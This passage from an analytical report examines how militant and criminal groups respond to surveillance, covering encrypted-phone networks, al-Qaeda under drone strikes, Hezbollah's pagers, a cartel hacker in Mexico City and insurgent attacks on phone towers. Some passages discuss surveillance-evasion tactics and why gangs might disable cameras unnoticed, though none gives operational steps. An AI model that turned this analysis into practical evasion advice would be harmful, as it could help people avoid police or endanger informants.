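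But a Palestinian group, the PFLP, had already bombed a Swissair flight in February 1970, almost three years before the searches began, so militants did not invent the method in response to them. Jenkins also argues that attacks on trains and buses later rose because the attackers wanted to kill large numbers of people, and stations and carriages were crowded. Some of those attacks might have hit planes if airports had been less secure, but nobody knows how many.

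The remaining hijackers also seem to have become harder to stop. Jenkins cites figures from the Israeli terrorism researcher Ariel Merari, who found that authorities thwarted 31% of attempted hijackings between 1967 and 1976 but only 18% between 1987 and 1996. This could be a selection effect like the one arrests have on gangs, with security deterring all but the most determined hijackers. Merari's percentages don't show that security had become useless, because they leave out people who never tried.

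Gaibulloev and Sandler, reviewing later research, argue that governments rely too much on defensive measures that deflect attacks and too little on going after the groups themselves. The airport searches and the embassy fortifications both seem likely to have deflected attacks, but the evidence doesn't show that defensive measures always do. The claim that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one rests on a few analyses of the same two decades.

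There is little newer evidence. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* maps the available research, and only one of the 70 studies it includes measured displacement or diffusion.

### From metal detectors to AI surveillance

Metal detectors made hijacking riskier at boarding, but militants could seize a building or kidnap someone in the street without passing through one. Software that links phones, payments and journeys works more like the budget cut described earlier, because kidnappers also have to meet, travel and spend money. Broad AI surveillance should therefore cause less substitution for each attack it prevents than metal detectors did. This prediction comes from theory, and the studies of airports and embassies can't test it.

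Some AI surveillance is much narrower. A facial recognition camera at a station entrance, for example, protects one place and recognizes only the people on its watchlist. For such systems, the experience of the 1970s is a better guide, and it suggests that committed militants would look for another target or rely on members the police don't know.

AI could also help protect some of the alternative targets. Jenkins says airport-style checks would not work for trains and buses, because there are too many passengers and the delays would ruin the service. Cameras can check people without stopping them, so they could provide some monitoring in places without checkpoints. But a camera that looks for known faces will miss an attacker with no record, whereas a metal detector reacts to a gun whoever is carrying it.

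Dugan and colleagues suggest that metal detectors worked better than the tighter screening of 1972 because everyone could see them. Intelligence services, by contrast, often hide what their software can do, so any shift to other targets or methods might begin only after arrests or leaks reveal it.

After 1973, militants appear to have switched to established methods that still let them take hostages, gain publicity or kill an opponent. Nothing in these studies resembles a jump to an unfamiliar technology. Online fraud using AI can bring a militant group money, but it can't provide prisoners to exchange. For a group that wants publicity, blacking out a city would be a closer substitute for a hijacking than fraud would, if the group had the skills to do it.

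## How groups hide from surveillance and turn it to their own use

A militant group that switches from hijacking to kidnapping, or a trafficker who changes route, still needs to talk and travel without police or soldiers following. Criminals have spent heavily on encrypted phones, while militants living under armed drones have mostly cut down on meetings, journeys and messages. Both approaches had serious drawbacks, and several times the authorities gained access to a group through a tool it had adopted for safety. A few groups have also used phone data and cameras to watch the people investigating them.

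### EncroChat

EncroChat sold modified smartphones with a hidden messaging service. The company removed the camera and GPS, according to The Record's *More than 6,500 arrested since French and Dutch police's EncroChat hack*. It also encrypted messages end to end, so police could not have read them with an ordinary wiretap. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) puts the price at about €1,000 for the phone and €1,500 for six months' service.

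Few people pay that much for ordinary messaging, so having one of the phones became a clue to criminal activity. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organized crime. They then discovered that it ran its service through servers in France.

In 2020, French and Dutch investigators got round EncroChat's encryption by putting malware on its users' phones. *EncroChat*, a legal chronology of the case, reports that they collected data from more than 66,000 users. The encryption was respectable, as the messaging system was based on the Signal protocol, the design behind the Signal app (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026, *A real-world law-enforcement hack*). But encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, and software on either phone can still read it.

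Police read EncroChat messages for about two months. A drug dealer in Bradford, quoted in VICE's *The EncroChat Hack Was Hailed as a Major Coup Against Gangsters*, recalled that people discussed drugs and prices without code words. "We got over-confident with Encro," the dealer said. On 13 June 2020 the company realised what had happened and told its customers to throw their phones away immediately, according to Eurojust and Europol.

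By June 2023, investigators had analysed more than 115 million conversations from an estimated 60,000 users, and police had arrested 6,558 people. The authorities also say they prevented around 100 assassinations, but that figure is harder to assess because some people who discussed killing a rival would never have done it.

French authorities have kept their exact method secret. Defence lawyers object that they can't test evidence without knowing how police obtained it, while French investigators fear that explaining the method would help other criminals avoid being caught the same way. Groups learn what surveillance can do partly from trials, so the dispute affects how they adapt as well as how fair the trials are.

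### Sky ECC and ANOM

Many EncroChat users moved to a rival service, Sky ECC. Sky ECC had about 170,000 users, and by mid-February 2021 the authorities could monitor some 70,000 of them, according to Eurojust's *Dealing with the criminal use of encryption*. Police made a large number of arrests on 9 March. Belgian investigators had helped break into the network. Almost five years later, Belga News Agency's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases* reported 470 new cases based on Sky ECC messages.

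Some users then bought phones from ANOM, a brand the FBI secretly ran. The bureau had closed an earlier encrypted-phone company, Phantom Secure, in 2018. American University recounts that the FBI persuaded one of that company's employees to become an informant and front ANOM, and manipulated well-known criminals into making the phones popular. The phones sent a copy of every message to a server from which the FBI received the data. In *FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, reports that demand for the phones rose after EncroChat shut down and again after Sky ECC did.

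*All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, describes how one distributor, Aurangzeb Ayub, promoted ANOM, itself a police trap, by contrasting it with the two services that police had already taken down. Dutch police had used a similar approach in 2017, when they ran the darknet market Hansa while the FBI closed its largest competitor.

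| Service | Users | Messages | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | about 60,000 | 115 million | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | about 170,000 | over 1 billion | over 1,200 convictions in the Belgian investigation |
| ANOM | about 12,000 devices | 27 million | about 1,200 arrests by February 2025 |

Despite its fame, the ANOM trap caught only a small share of the users displaced when Sky ECC shut down. ANOM had about 3,000 active users before the shutdown and about 9,000 afterwards, according to court documents described by Corder, Perry and Spagat. Even if all 6,000 newcomers came from Sky ECC, they made up less than 4% of Sky ECC's users.

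Experts told VICE in 2022 that most top British drug criminals were combining ordinary encrypted apps, such as WhatsApp and Signal, with meetings in person. Some had fled abroad. The European Commission cites a 2025 Europol assessment that criminals increasingly use end-to-end encrypted apps. Criminals who use ordinary apps are harder for police to identify, because using WhatsApp, unlike owning an EncroChat phone, doesn't suggest that someone is a criminal.

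Specialist encrypted messaging services didn't disappear either. Dutch police found one called MATRIX on the phone of a man convicted of murdering a journalist. New users could join only by invitation, and its founders believed it was more secure than its predecessors. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* describes how Dutch and French authorities closed it too.

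### A single point of failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each use a different way of communicating, and police have a 10% chance of breaking into each one in a given year. On average, police expose ten gangs a year. Now suppose all 100 switch to the same, better-protected phone, which police have only a 5% chance of breaking into each year. The average drops to five gangs a year. But police now learn nothing in most years, and about one year in 20 they read every gang's messages at once, including both sides of any deal between gangs.

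The chance is also likely to rise above 5%. Police devoted three years and a joint international team to a system with 60,000 users, which they wouldn't do for one gang's phones. If the extra effort pushes the chance above 10%, the shared phone is worse than the separate methods even on average.

Some users tried to spread the risk. An FBI affidavit quoted by Gizmodo describes criminals who arranged drug shipments on ANOM and hid the proceeds using Sky ECC or another brand, Ciphr. This would have limited the damage if police had broken into only one service, but they had got into Sky ECC as well.

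Stored messages can expose people years after they stop using a service. In 2026, five years after police closed Sky ECC, Eurojust launched an operation to coordinate new cases in the Western Balkans based on Sky ECC data (Eurojust, 2026). heise online's *Decrypted chats* reports more than 230 arrests in another set of raids that used messages from Sky ECC and ANOM. The Belgian investigation also reached people who were useful to a gang because they were respectable, including lawyers and an employee of the Antwerp public prosecutor's office.

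None of this seems to have made cocaine scarce. In the Netherlands, its purity rose from 65% in 2018 to 71% in 2021, while the price stayed at about €50 a gram. Another Bradford supplier told VICE that new dealers quickly replaced the ones police had arrested. Record production in South America may have masked some of the effect, but a large and lasting shortage would have been easy to notice.

The hacks also provide unusually good evidence of how criminals hide. Court files usually overrepresent careless people, but malware on EncroChat's phones exposed careful users too. By 2023, the number of arrests was about 11% of the estimated number of users, so even a successful attack on the whole system left most users free, at least for a time.

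EncroChat messages reveal much less about people who never used the service. A London cocaine supplier whom VICE calls Tyrone, who has avoided any major conviction, said that "most of the smart people didn't get on EncroChat at all". He has an obvious reason to think so, and nobody can check his claim, because the people he means left no messages there.

### Al-Qaeda under the drones

The US began drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004 and greatly increased them from 2008. The drones could watch people for long periods and then fire on them. Like Brazil's radar, the programme combined detection with deadly force, so its effects were probably larger than those of surveillance alone.

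*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, by Mir and Moore, uses geographic records of violence and details of US-Pakistani cooperation to estimate how the US drone programme in Pakistan affected insurgent violence. Before the programme, insurgents in the area it covered carried out about 21 attacks a month, with about 100 casualties. Mir and Moore associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The damage from the strikes was too small to account for this fall. They attribute much of it to insurgents' fear of being targeted, which led them to move and communicate less and to trust each other less.

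Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, which draws on interviews and other material, adds that leaders and fighters suspected one another of spying for the drones. This suspicion also made it hard for al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban to use new recruits. Mir thinks the campaign worked because the US knew the local population in detail, from intercepted communications, Pakistani data and long observation, and could act quickly on what it knew. He argues that the US struggled in Yemen, where it long lacked both advantages. Software that links data can supply much of that detailed knowledge, but not the ability to act on it.

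Al-Qaeda's own letters show how its leaders weighed security against efficiency. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) examines more than 400 Arabic documents from the house where US forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. In one from 2006, a senior leader known as Sheikh Saeed described "an inverse relationship" between getting work done and taking every precaution. At that time the leaders mostly put the work first. As late as 2009 they were still meeting Taliban delegations and running a leadership course.

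In April 2010 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, ordered a halt to meetings. That summer bin Laden let another senior leader, Attiya Abd al-Rahman, reduce movement in the region. In October bin Laden told Zawahiri to communicate through no more than two people, even if this delayed some of the work. By early 2011 Attiya was warning that his next letter might take two or three months. Al-Qaeda's North African branch had asked in March 2010 how to answer a truce offer from Mauritania, and bin Laden still hadn't decided in October.

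The leaders took about two years to change their habits under frequent strikes, so a study of the first 12 months would have found little adaptation.

Al-Qaeda's leaders were slower but could still organize violence. In May 2010 the group sent a German member to lead 15 militants in an attack on Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and bin Laden later sent instructions for a plot against oil tankers. Some members defied their leaders in 2010, but others had done so before the restrictions began, and the group was also running short of money. The study reasonably describes the evidence on leaders' control as mixed. It may also understate the damage, because it assumes that a problem didn't exist if no letter mentions it.

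The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Secret cache of al Qaeda messages to Osama bin Laden* (2015) reports that al-Qaeda also tried to hack the drones and failed. Otherwise its members mostly responded by doing less and using less technology, which counts against the idea that surveillance drives groups towards advanced tools. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, though, because no AI system available in 2010 could have done a courier's job.

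Bin Laden also feared surveillance that may not have existed. He worried, for example, that ransom money might carry marks visible from the sky. Imagined surveillance can slow a group down as much as real surveillance, without the government spending any money.

### Leaving Waziristan

Al-Qaeda had settled in the tribal areas partly because the authorities were arresting its members in Pakistan's cities. The drones then made the tribal areas dangerous too. By October 2010 Attiya was moving people from Waziristan into eastern Afghanistan, and in January 2011 bin Laden authorized a complete evacuation. He reasoned that once his men had dispersed, the Americans could no longer concentrate their surveillance on them.

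Some men refused to go and said they would rather die than be arrested. Bin Laden disagreed, and wrote in a letter that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security errors. He sent the letter less than a week before the raid that killed him. He had avoided phones and relied on couriers, and the CIA had found his house by tracing one of the couriers.

*The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) finds that drone strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in Pakistani cities, while attacks on government targets did not fall. The paper argues that the strikes drove militants into cities, where they faced unfamiliar ground and stronger security forces and so chose easier victims.

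This finding and Mir and Moore's can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Violence can halve under the drones while some of it moves to a city hundreds of kilometres away, just as thefts in Ecuador rose beyond the cameras' view. We can't tell from the captured letters how much violence moved, because they cover al-Qaeda's leaders and not the Pakistan Taliban, which carried out many of the attacks in cities. The drones probably reduced violence in Waziristan, but that drop alone is a poor guide to their effect on Pakistan as a whole.

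### Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, also turned to simpler technology to avoid surveillance. In February 2024, while Israeli strikes were killing its commanders, its leader Hassan Nasrallah told fighters and their families to get rid of their mobile phones, which he called Israeli agents. Hezbollah handed out thousands of pagers, an older device that receives short messages by radio and reveals much less about its owner than a phone.

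On 17 September 2024, Hezbollah's pagers exploded across Lebanon. Israel had hidden explosives in them and sold them to the group through front companies. Lebanon's health ministry initially counted 12 dead, including two children, and about 2,800 injured. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day and killed more people.

The pagers had the same weakness as ANOM phones. A group that rejects ordinary phones has to get another device in bulk, usually from a supplier it can't inspect well, and whoever controls that supplier can reach everyone who carries the device. Nasrallah's warning probably didn't give Israel the idea, because retired Israeli agents said in a television interview that they had begun work on the pagers in 2022 and on the walkie-talkies about ten years before the attack.

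The attack shows that a group can reduce one risk and take on a larger one without noticing. It doesn't prove that Hezbollah was wrong to give up phones, because pagers may have saved some fighters from air strikes in the preceding months, and nobody can know how many strikes were avoided.

### The cartel's hacker in Mexico City

Some groups turn surveillance against the authorities. A June 2025 audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes the best-known case, that of a cartel hacker in Mexico City. In 2018, the FBI was working on the case of the Sinaloa cartel and its former leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán.

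The account has different sources for different parts:

- An individual connected to the cartel told an FBI case agent that the cartel had hired the hacker, who offered a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest". One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché, an official posted to the embassy. From the official's phone number, the hacker got a record of calls and the phone's location.
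- The hacker also tracked the official on the city's own cameras, by the FBI's account, and so learned whom the official was meeting.
- According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and in some instances to kill them.

The first two parts are believable because the techniques existed and the FBI had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed it. The link to the killings is less certain. The audit gives no names or number of victims, and an appendix uses the looser phrase "intimidate and/or kill" for what the cartel did with the information. Cartels can also identify informants in other ways, such as by bribing officials, so some of those people might have died anyway.

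The audit doesn't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras. Someone could have broken into the system or paid an employee to look. The audit also doesn't mention AI. A person can follow one known official by hand, but picking unknown informants out of thousands of passers-by would take far more work. Better software would help a cartel most with that task.

Another example in the audit needed even less skill. The leader of an organized crime family suspected an employee of informing for the FBI, and searched the call logs on the employee's phone for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. Both groups relied on records that others had created for ordinary reasons. The cartel needed the cameras to keep working, so it had a reason not to destroy them.

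### Criminals' own cameras

Gangs can put up their own cameras instead of breaking into a city's. In 2015, officials in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas took down 39 cameras that criminals had mounted around the border city of Reynosa to watch the security forces. More recently, soldiers and police have repeatedly removed hidden cameras in Culiacán, where factions of the Sinaloa cartel began fighting each other in September 2024. These cameras do much the same job as human lookouts, who have long watched for police on street corners.

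A few people can break into cameras on a large scale without a cartel's money. In November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people who had between them hacked more than 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses. Some of the four sold sexual footage. They weren't responding to surveillance, so the case isn't evidence of why a watched group would hack cameras.

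These cases don't show how often criminals take over surveillance, and they probably misrepresent which methods are most common. A patrol can find and photograph a camera on a pole, but a bribed operator who looks up one extra street leaves almost no trace. The FBI learned about the hacker in Mexico City because somebody connected to the cartel contacted an agent. Cities could look for similar breaches by checking who viewed which cameras and when, though this would catch an outsider more easily than an operator whose job is to watch the screens.

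## When groups attack phone networks, cameras and other infrastructure

The hacker in Mexico City could follow people on the city's cameras only while the cameras worked. Insurgents also have a reason to leave mobile phone networks running, since they use them to organize, but the networks also help the state find them. The Taliban in Afghanistan, Boko Haram in Nigeria and the Naxalites, Maoist rebels in India, all attacked phone towers. Insurgents in Iraq often attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone networks. In 2005 the head of Iraq's communications regulator reported that militants were threatening companies over delays in putting up towers.

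### What phones do for each side

Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security* (2015), explain the difference with a model in which phones help rebels to organize, civilians to inform on them safely, and the government to listen in. It has three steps:

1. The rebels choose a level of violence, v.
2. Civilians, treated as a single person, decide how much information to give the government, i.
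3. Either the government or the rebels end up controlling the area.

The government's chance of control is

p = γ × (i + e)

where e is the information it gets without civilians' help, for instance from intercepted calls, and γ is how well it turns information into control. The civilians' expected payoff is

u(c + g − n) × p + u(c − v) × (1 − p) − (1 − α) × r × i

Here c is their ordinary consumption, g is the value of government services, n is how much they prefer the rebels, and r is the harm that rebels do to informers. Phones protect informers by the amount α, and u converts all this into how well off the civilians feel. The rebels' payoff is

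A(v) × (1 − p) − B(v × (1 − τ))

where A is the cost that violence imposes on the government, B is the cost of organizing it, and τ is how much phones reduce that cost. Each extra unit of violence achieves less than the last and costs more.

In this model civilians tell the government either everything or nothing. If u simply counts gains and losses one for one, they inform when

v > n − g + (1 − α) × r ÷ γ

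The right-hand side is the most violence civilians will tolerate. Rebels usually stay at or below that level, so the threat of tips can restrain them even if nobody calls. They exceed it only when they gain enough from the extra violence to accept being informed on.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on the network. Let n = 2, g = 4, r = 6 and γ = 0.5. Phones raise α from 0 to 0.5 and e from 0.1 to 0.2. A is ten times the square root of v, and B is the square of v × (1 − τ), divided by four.

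| | No phones | Phones that don't help rebels organize (τ = 0) | Phones that help them a lot (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence civilians tolerate | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Violence rebels choose | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rebels' cost of organizing it | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Rebels' payoff | 15.1 | 14 | 17 |

Destroying the network is not an option in the model, but the payoffs suggest when it would be worthwhile. If phones don't help the rebels organize, they would give up as much as 1.1 to be rid of them. If phones help a lot, they would give up as much as 1.9 to keep them. Destruction should therefore appeal most where three conditions hold:

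- Informers are in serious danger without phones but can call safely with them.
- The government can intercept calls and act on them quickly.
- The rebels can organize well enough without phones.

Even then, the gain has to exceed the costs of the attack, including lost income and public anger.

Violence is lower with phones in both cases in the table, even though the rebels want phones in one of them. This could explain why insurgents in Iraq wanted more coverage even though phones seem to have reduced violence there. The insurgents may have been right to want phones if easier organization was worth more to them than the attacks they gave up, though Shapiro and Siegel suspect that they miscalculated.

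Shapiro and Siegel intend the model for governments that could control almost any area if they knew enough, not for weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. They also accept that nobody can measure its parameters consistently across conflicts. An analyst who already knows that a group attacked the towers can therefore always find values that make the attack look sensible. The model is more useful for suggesting what to check, such as whether the group's members relied on phones.

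### Iraq's phone network, 2004–2009

At the start of 2004, fewer than 10% of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) tested how insurgent attacks changed as coverage spread. They used the dates when Zain, the largest provider, switched on 2,416 tower sites, and military records of about 169,000 attacks up to February 2009.

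Their first test compared 63 districts month by month to see whether attacks fell after a district gained more towers than usual. In the strictest version, which accounted for how the war changed over time in each province, 1.8 extra towers were associated with 1.1 fewer attacks the following month, about 10% of the average. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, and the effect faded after about two months.

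The second test compared attacks within a few kilometres of each tower in the 120 days before and after it went live. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. If Zain had just been building where violence was about to fall anyway, attacks should have dropped around both kinds of tower.

Attacks dropped mainly around the towers that brought new coverage. Around towers where at least half of the area covered was new to the network, attacks fell by 0.67 more per 15 days than around the other towers. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from almost zero to 1.3. The result for roadside bombs was much clearer, with 0.45 fewer attempts.

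Mortar and rocket attacks rose by 0.12 around the same towers. Shapiro and Weidmann interpret this as insurgents switching from roadside bombs to weapons they can fire from further away, where fewer people in the covered area will see them. The rise was much smaller than the fall in roadside bombs. Attacks also fell in the four kilometres beyond the new coverage, so insurgents don't seem to have just moved their attacks to neighbouring areas.

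Shapiro and Weidmann think that tips from civilians explain most of the effect. They reason that intercepted calls mainly help to catch leaders who operate over a wide area, so interception would reduce violence across a district but not particularly around a new tower. Tips from neighbours should reduce violence both across the district and near the tower, and it fell in both. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informers probably had the most to fear from being seen talking to soldiers.

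This is plausible but indirect, because intercepted calls could also lead soldiers to a local bomb-making team, which would reduce attacks near a tower without any tips. The estimate for Sunni areas is also imprecise. The whole study assumes that violence didn't affect exactly when towers went up. The people who built the network said land disputes and slow officials had caused the delays, but construction slowed during the worst year of the war.

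The result may not apply to governments that can't act on what they learn. Shapiro and Weidmann cite a study of Africa in which new phone coverage raised the chance of recorded conflict by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Part of that rise may come from better reporting, since people with phones can tell others about an attack.

### Evidence on tips

If phones reduce violence through tips, researchers should be able to track the tips. Shaver (2016), in *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*, obtained daily records from a hotline that British forces ran around Basra, in southern Iraq. From June 2006 to February 2007, the hotline received about four credible tips a day, roughly 1% of all calls. Most of the rest were malicious or nuisance calls. On the worst day, nine tips arrived among 2,122 false calls.

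Days with more tips still tended to be followed by more discoveries of roadside bombs and weapons caches, and about a week later by fewer bomb and mortar attacks. Total violence was largely unrelated to tips. The draft has only 310 days of data and tests many outcomes at many time lags, so some of these patterns could be chance.

The false calls suggest an option the model leaves out, which is that insurgents could swamp a hotline to block some tips while still using their own phones. The Islamic State went further in Mosul and suspended mobile service, reportedly to stop residents from phoning in targets for air strikes.

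*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) uses 97,006 records of information from civilians in Afghanistan. Tips rose after insurgents injured or killed bystanders, and soldiers found about one more roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs. These findings support the claim that informing matters, but they are weaker evidence about phones, because much of the information came through personal contacts and not hotlines.

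*Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* (Gonzalez, 2022), an unfinished working paper, studies how phone coverage affected attacks in Afghanistan. Gonzalez divided the country into one-kilometre squares and calculated the signal in each from the terrain and tower positions. He then compared squares that had just enough signal for a call with squares that had just too little. In 2012, coverage reduced the chance of any attack in a square by 2.4 percentage points, from about 4%.

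That effect is very large, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Gonzalez chose the signal level that counts as coverage partly because attacks visibly dropped at that level, which makes the drop look more convincing than it is. The covered squares were also almost 700 metres higher on average than the uncovered ones. He adjusts for height and slope, but the higher ground may differ in other ways that affect fighting.

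The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the effect holds even where people favour the insurgents. Coverage made no detectable difference in villages of the Ghilzai, the tribal confederation that supplied much of the Taliban's leadership, but cut the chance of a nearby attack by 14 percentage points in villages of the rival Durrani confederation. The model predicts this pattern, since people who prefer the rebels have little reason to call the police, but both estimates are so imprecise that the effect may not differ between the two groups of villages.

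### The Taliban's night-time shutdowns

In early 2008 the Taliban attacked about a dozen phone towers in two months and forced companies in southern Afghanistan to switch off service at night. NATO forces had recently killed scores of Taliban field commanders, and the Taliban blamed phones for giving away the commanders' positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Taliban's new strategy is pushing the wrong buttons* reports that the shutdowns affected more than a quarter of a million people and caused public outrage, with one businessman asking why the Taliban couldn't just turn off their own phones.

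The Taliban may have imposed phone network shutdowns, rather than just giving up their own phones, because a fighter who turns off his phone can't stop his neighbours from using theirs. Another possible reason, suggested by the Afghan communications minister, is that commanders struggled to make their men give up phones. The minister had also heard that some fighters were complaining about the shutdowns, and the Taliban were reportedly considering relaxing them.

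The practice was still in place in 2011, when The New York Times' *Taliban limiting cellphone service to exert influence* described signals disappearing at 8 p.m. every day in Lashkar Gah, a provincial capital. IWPR's *Overnight Ban on Telecoms in Afghan Provinces* reported that residents of the northern provinces of Baghlan and Kunduz later lost service from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. A Taliban spokesman told IWPR that Afghan and foreign forces had traced and attacked the group's fighters through their phone signals.

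This case has much of the evidence that would support a link to surveillance. The demands followed successful tracking, they concerned the network that made the tracking possible, and the group gave tracking as its reason. The night-time hours are also consistent with this link, if fighters moved and neighbours called mainly after dark. A night-time shutdown also let the Taliban, and the businesses they taxed, use phones during the day, which destroying the towers would have prevented.

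The Taliban also wanted money. In January 2016, Business Standard's *Afghan Taliban demands hefty 'protection tax' from telecom companies* described a secret meeting near the Pakistani city of Quetta, where Taliban leaders demanded a tax from four phone companies in exchange for leaving their sites and staff alone. Industry officials said the leaders had noticed how much the Afghan government was raising from its new tax on phone operators. The Afghan news channel TOLOnews reports that the telecoms regulator considered hundreds of towers under threat from extortion.

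Other motives overlapped with these two. Controlling when a whole city could make calls was a display of power. According to the Afghan Studies Center's *Taliban block cellphone service in southern Afghanistan*, an Afghan defence official thought that one shutdown in the south might protect the opium harvest from informers. That would still be a response to monitoring, but its purpose would be to protect income.

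A burned tower alone isn't enough to establish the motive, since the Taliban could punish a company for keeping its network on at night, for not paying, or for both. The timing suggests that they were mainly worried about being tracked in 2008 and that money became more important later. Extortion may also have protected more towers than it destroyed, because a group that gets some of its income from phone companies has a reason not to ruin them.

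There is little evidence on whether the shutdowns worked. In Gonzalez's data for 2012, phone coverage was associated with about a 40% lower chance of an attack at night, compared with about 50% by day. If the Taliban had shut down most of the network at night, the nighttime association should have largely disappeared. Either most towers stayed on, or part of his estimated effect comes from something other than phones.

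### Boko Haram in September 2012

In February 2012, a spokesman for Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, said the group would target phone companies for allegedly revealing information about its followers. Nigeria had recently begun requiring phone users to register with fingerprints and a photograph, and its security services had tracked suspects by phone. In September, attackers hit at least 31 phone towers in six northern states within about two days, according to an Associated Press survey carried by TechCentral.

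Boko Haram claimed responsibility in a statement quoted in IOL's *Sect claims Nigeria telecoms attacks*, saying it had attacked the companies "because of the help they are giving to security agents". It had named the same targets and given the same reason six months before the attacks, which makes this an unusually clear case of a group attacking infrastructure because of surveillance.

Even so, surveillance may explain the choice of target better than it explains the violence. TechCentral reports that the same attackers burned two primary schools, an electoral office and the fire service in the city of Damaturu. Boko Haram had killed more than 660 people that year by September, according to the Associated Press. A group this violent might have destroyed something else if the companies had refused to help the police.

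Boko Haram's attacks on phone infrastructure probably hurt the group too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Boko Haram Attacking Nigeria's Mobile Phone Infrastructure* (2012) finds the goal unclear and presumes that the group's members used mobile phones themselves. Under the model, the attacks made sense if tracking harmed the group more than phones helped it. The group may also have meant to frighten the phone companies out of cooperating, which could work even if engineers repaired every tower.

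### Al-Shabaab in Kenya

Al-Shabaab, a militant group based in Somalia, has repeatedly destroyed phone masts in north-eastern Kenya, where police often guard them. India's government has similarly planned new masts on police bases in areas where the Naxalites operate. Police guards make an attack riskier, but they also give militants who want to kill police officers another reason to attack.

The motive is less clear in Kenya than in Nigeria. Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab militants destroy communication equipment in Kenya* reports that earlier attacks aimed to disrupt communications in the area. Disrupting them could stop residents from informing on fighters, but it could also stop a police post from calling for help during a raid. If al-Shabaab wanted to stop calls for help, it would have the same reason to attack the mast even if nobody had ever used it for surveillance.

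A confidential security report, described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Somalia based telecom company allegedly financing terror group to destroy communication masts*, claims that a Somali phone company paid al-Shabaab up to $3 million, partly to drive Kenyan competitors out of the border region. The report doesn't name its evidence, and it also mentions two other aims: cutting off the security forces and building a militant-run state. The company could have paid for attacks al-Shabaab wanted to carry out anyway.

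Kenya's army faces similar accusations. Somalia Newsroom's *Al-Shabaab and Kenya's Tit-for-Tat Destruction of Telecom Infrastructure* (2020) reports estimates by the Somali company Hormuud and Somalia's government that Kenyan forces did $2 million to $5 million of damage to Hormuud's masts. The army may have wanted to hamper al-Shabaab's communications, though one Hormuud official also suspected a commercial motive. If both sides destroy masts, each presumably thinks the other gains more from them.

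Changes in the number of attacks may have little to do with phones. *Why are al-Shabaab attacks rising in north-eastern Kenya?*, by ACLED, an organization that records political violence, attributes a recent surge to military operations in Somalia that pushed fighters across the border. More fighters in the area would probably mean more attacks on phone masts, even if monitoring did not change.

Evidence from Pakistan supports the idea that militants need phones themselves. Pakistan's government has cut mobile service on days when it feared attacks. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that terrorist violence fell on those days and rose the day after, so some groups may have delayed attacks until service returned. Waiting is harder for a group whose attack has put a network out of service for months.

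### Cameras and plate readers

Under the model, groups are likely to be more willing to break cameras than phone towers. A police camera adds to what the government knows but doesn't help a group that has no access to the footage. Breaking a camera should also cause less anger, because it doesn't cut off the neighbours' phones.

Destroying a plate reader usually brings little benefit, however, because each one covers a single stretch of road, while a phone tower may serve everyone within several kilometres. In a city with hundreds of readers, a gang would have to break many to hide one journey, and police would know from the damage where to look. Using another road or car is normally easier, as in the smuggling example, unless the gang passes the same reader often.

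Software that combines sources further reduces the benefit of attacking any one of them. If police track a gang through ten equally useful sources and the gang destroys one, e falls by only a tenth. AI surveillance therefore gives groups less reason to attack any one part of the system, even though they have more reason to want all of it gone. The exceptions are parts that many cameras depend on, such as a control room, a network link or a power supply.

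Some of the best-known damage to cameras has come from protesters. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong pulled down lampposts fitted with cameras and sensors because they feared facial recognition, which the government said the lampposts didn't have. In London, opponents of a daily charge on more polluting vehicles have damaged many of the plate-reading cameras that enforce it. Neither group was a criminal organization under pressure from the police, so their actions are poor evidence of what a drug gang would do.

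It is hard to tell from a simple count of broken cameras whether protesters or gangs broke them. Protesters usually want attention, and tend to damage cameras during a political dispute and publicize the damage. A gang would gain more from a camera failing unnoticed on a route it uses, shortly before a shipment or a robbery. Police could look for this pattern by comparing camera faults with later crimes on the same roads, but they would have to account for busy streets having more of both.

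Gangs may also attack cameras to show who controls a neighbourhood, much as the Taliban's evening phone shutdowns showed who was in control. The camera would then be a target because it symbolises the state, and attacking a police station or a patrol car might serve the same purpose.

### Power, water and data centres

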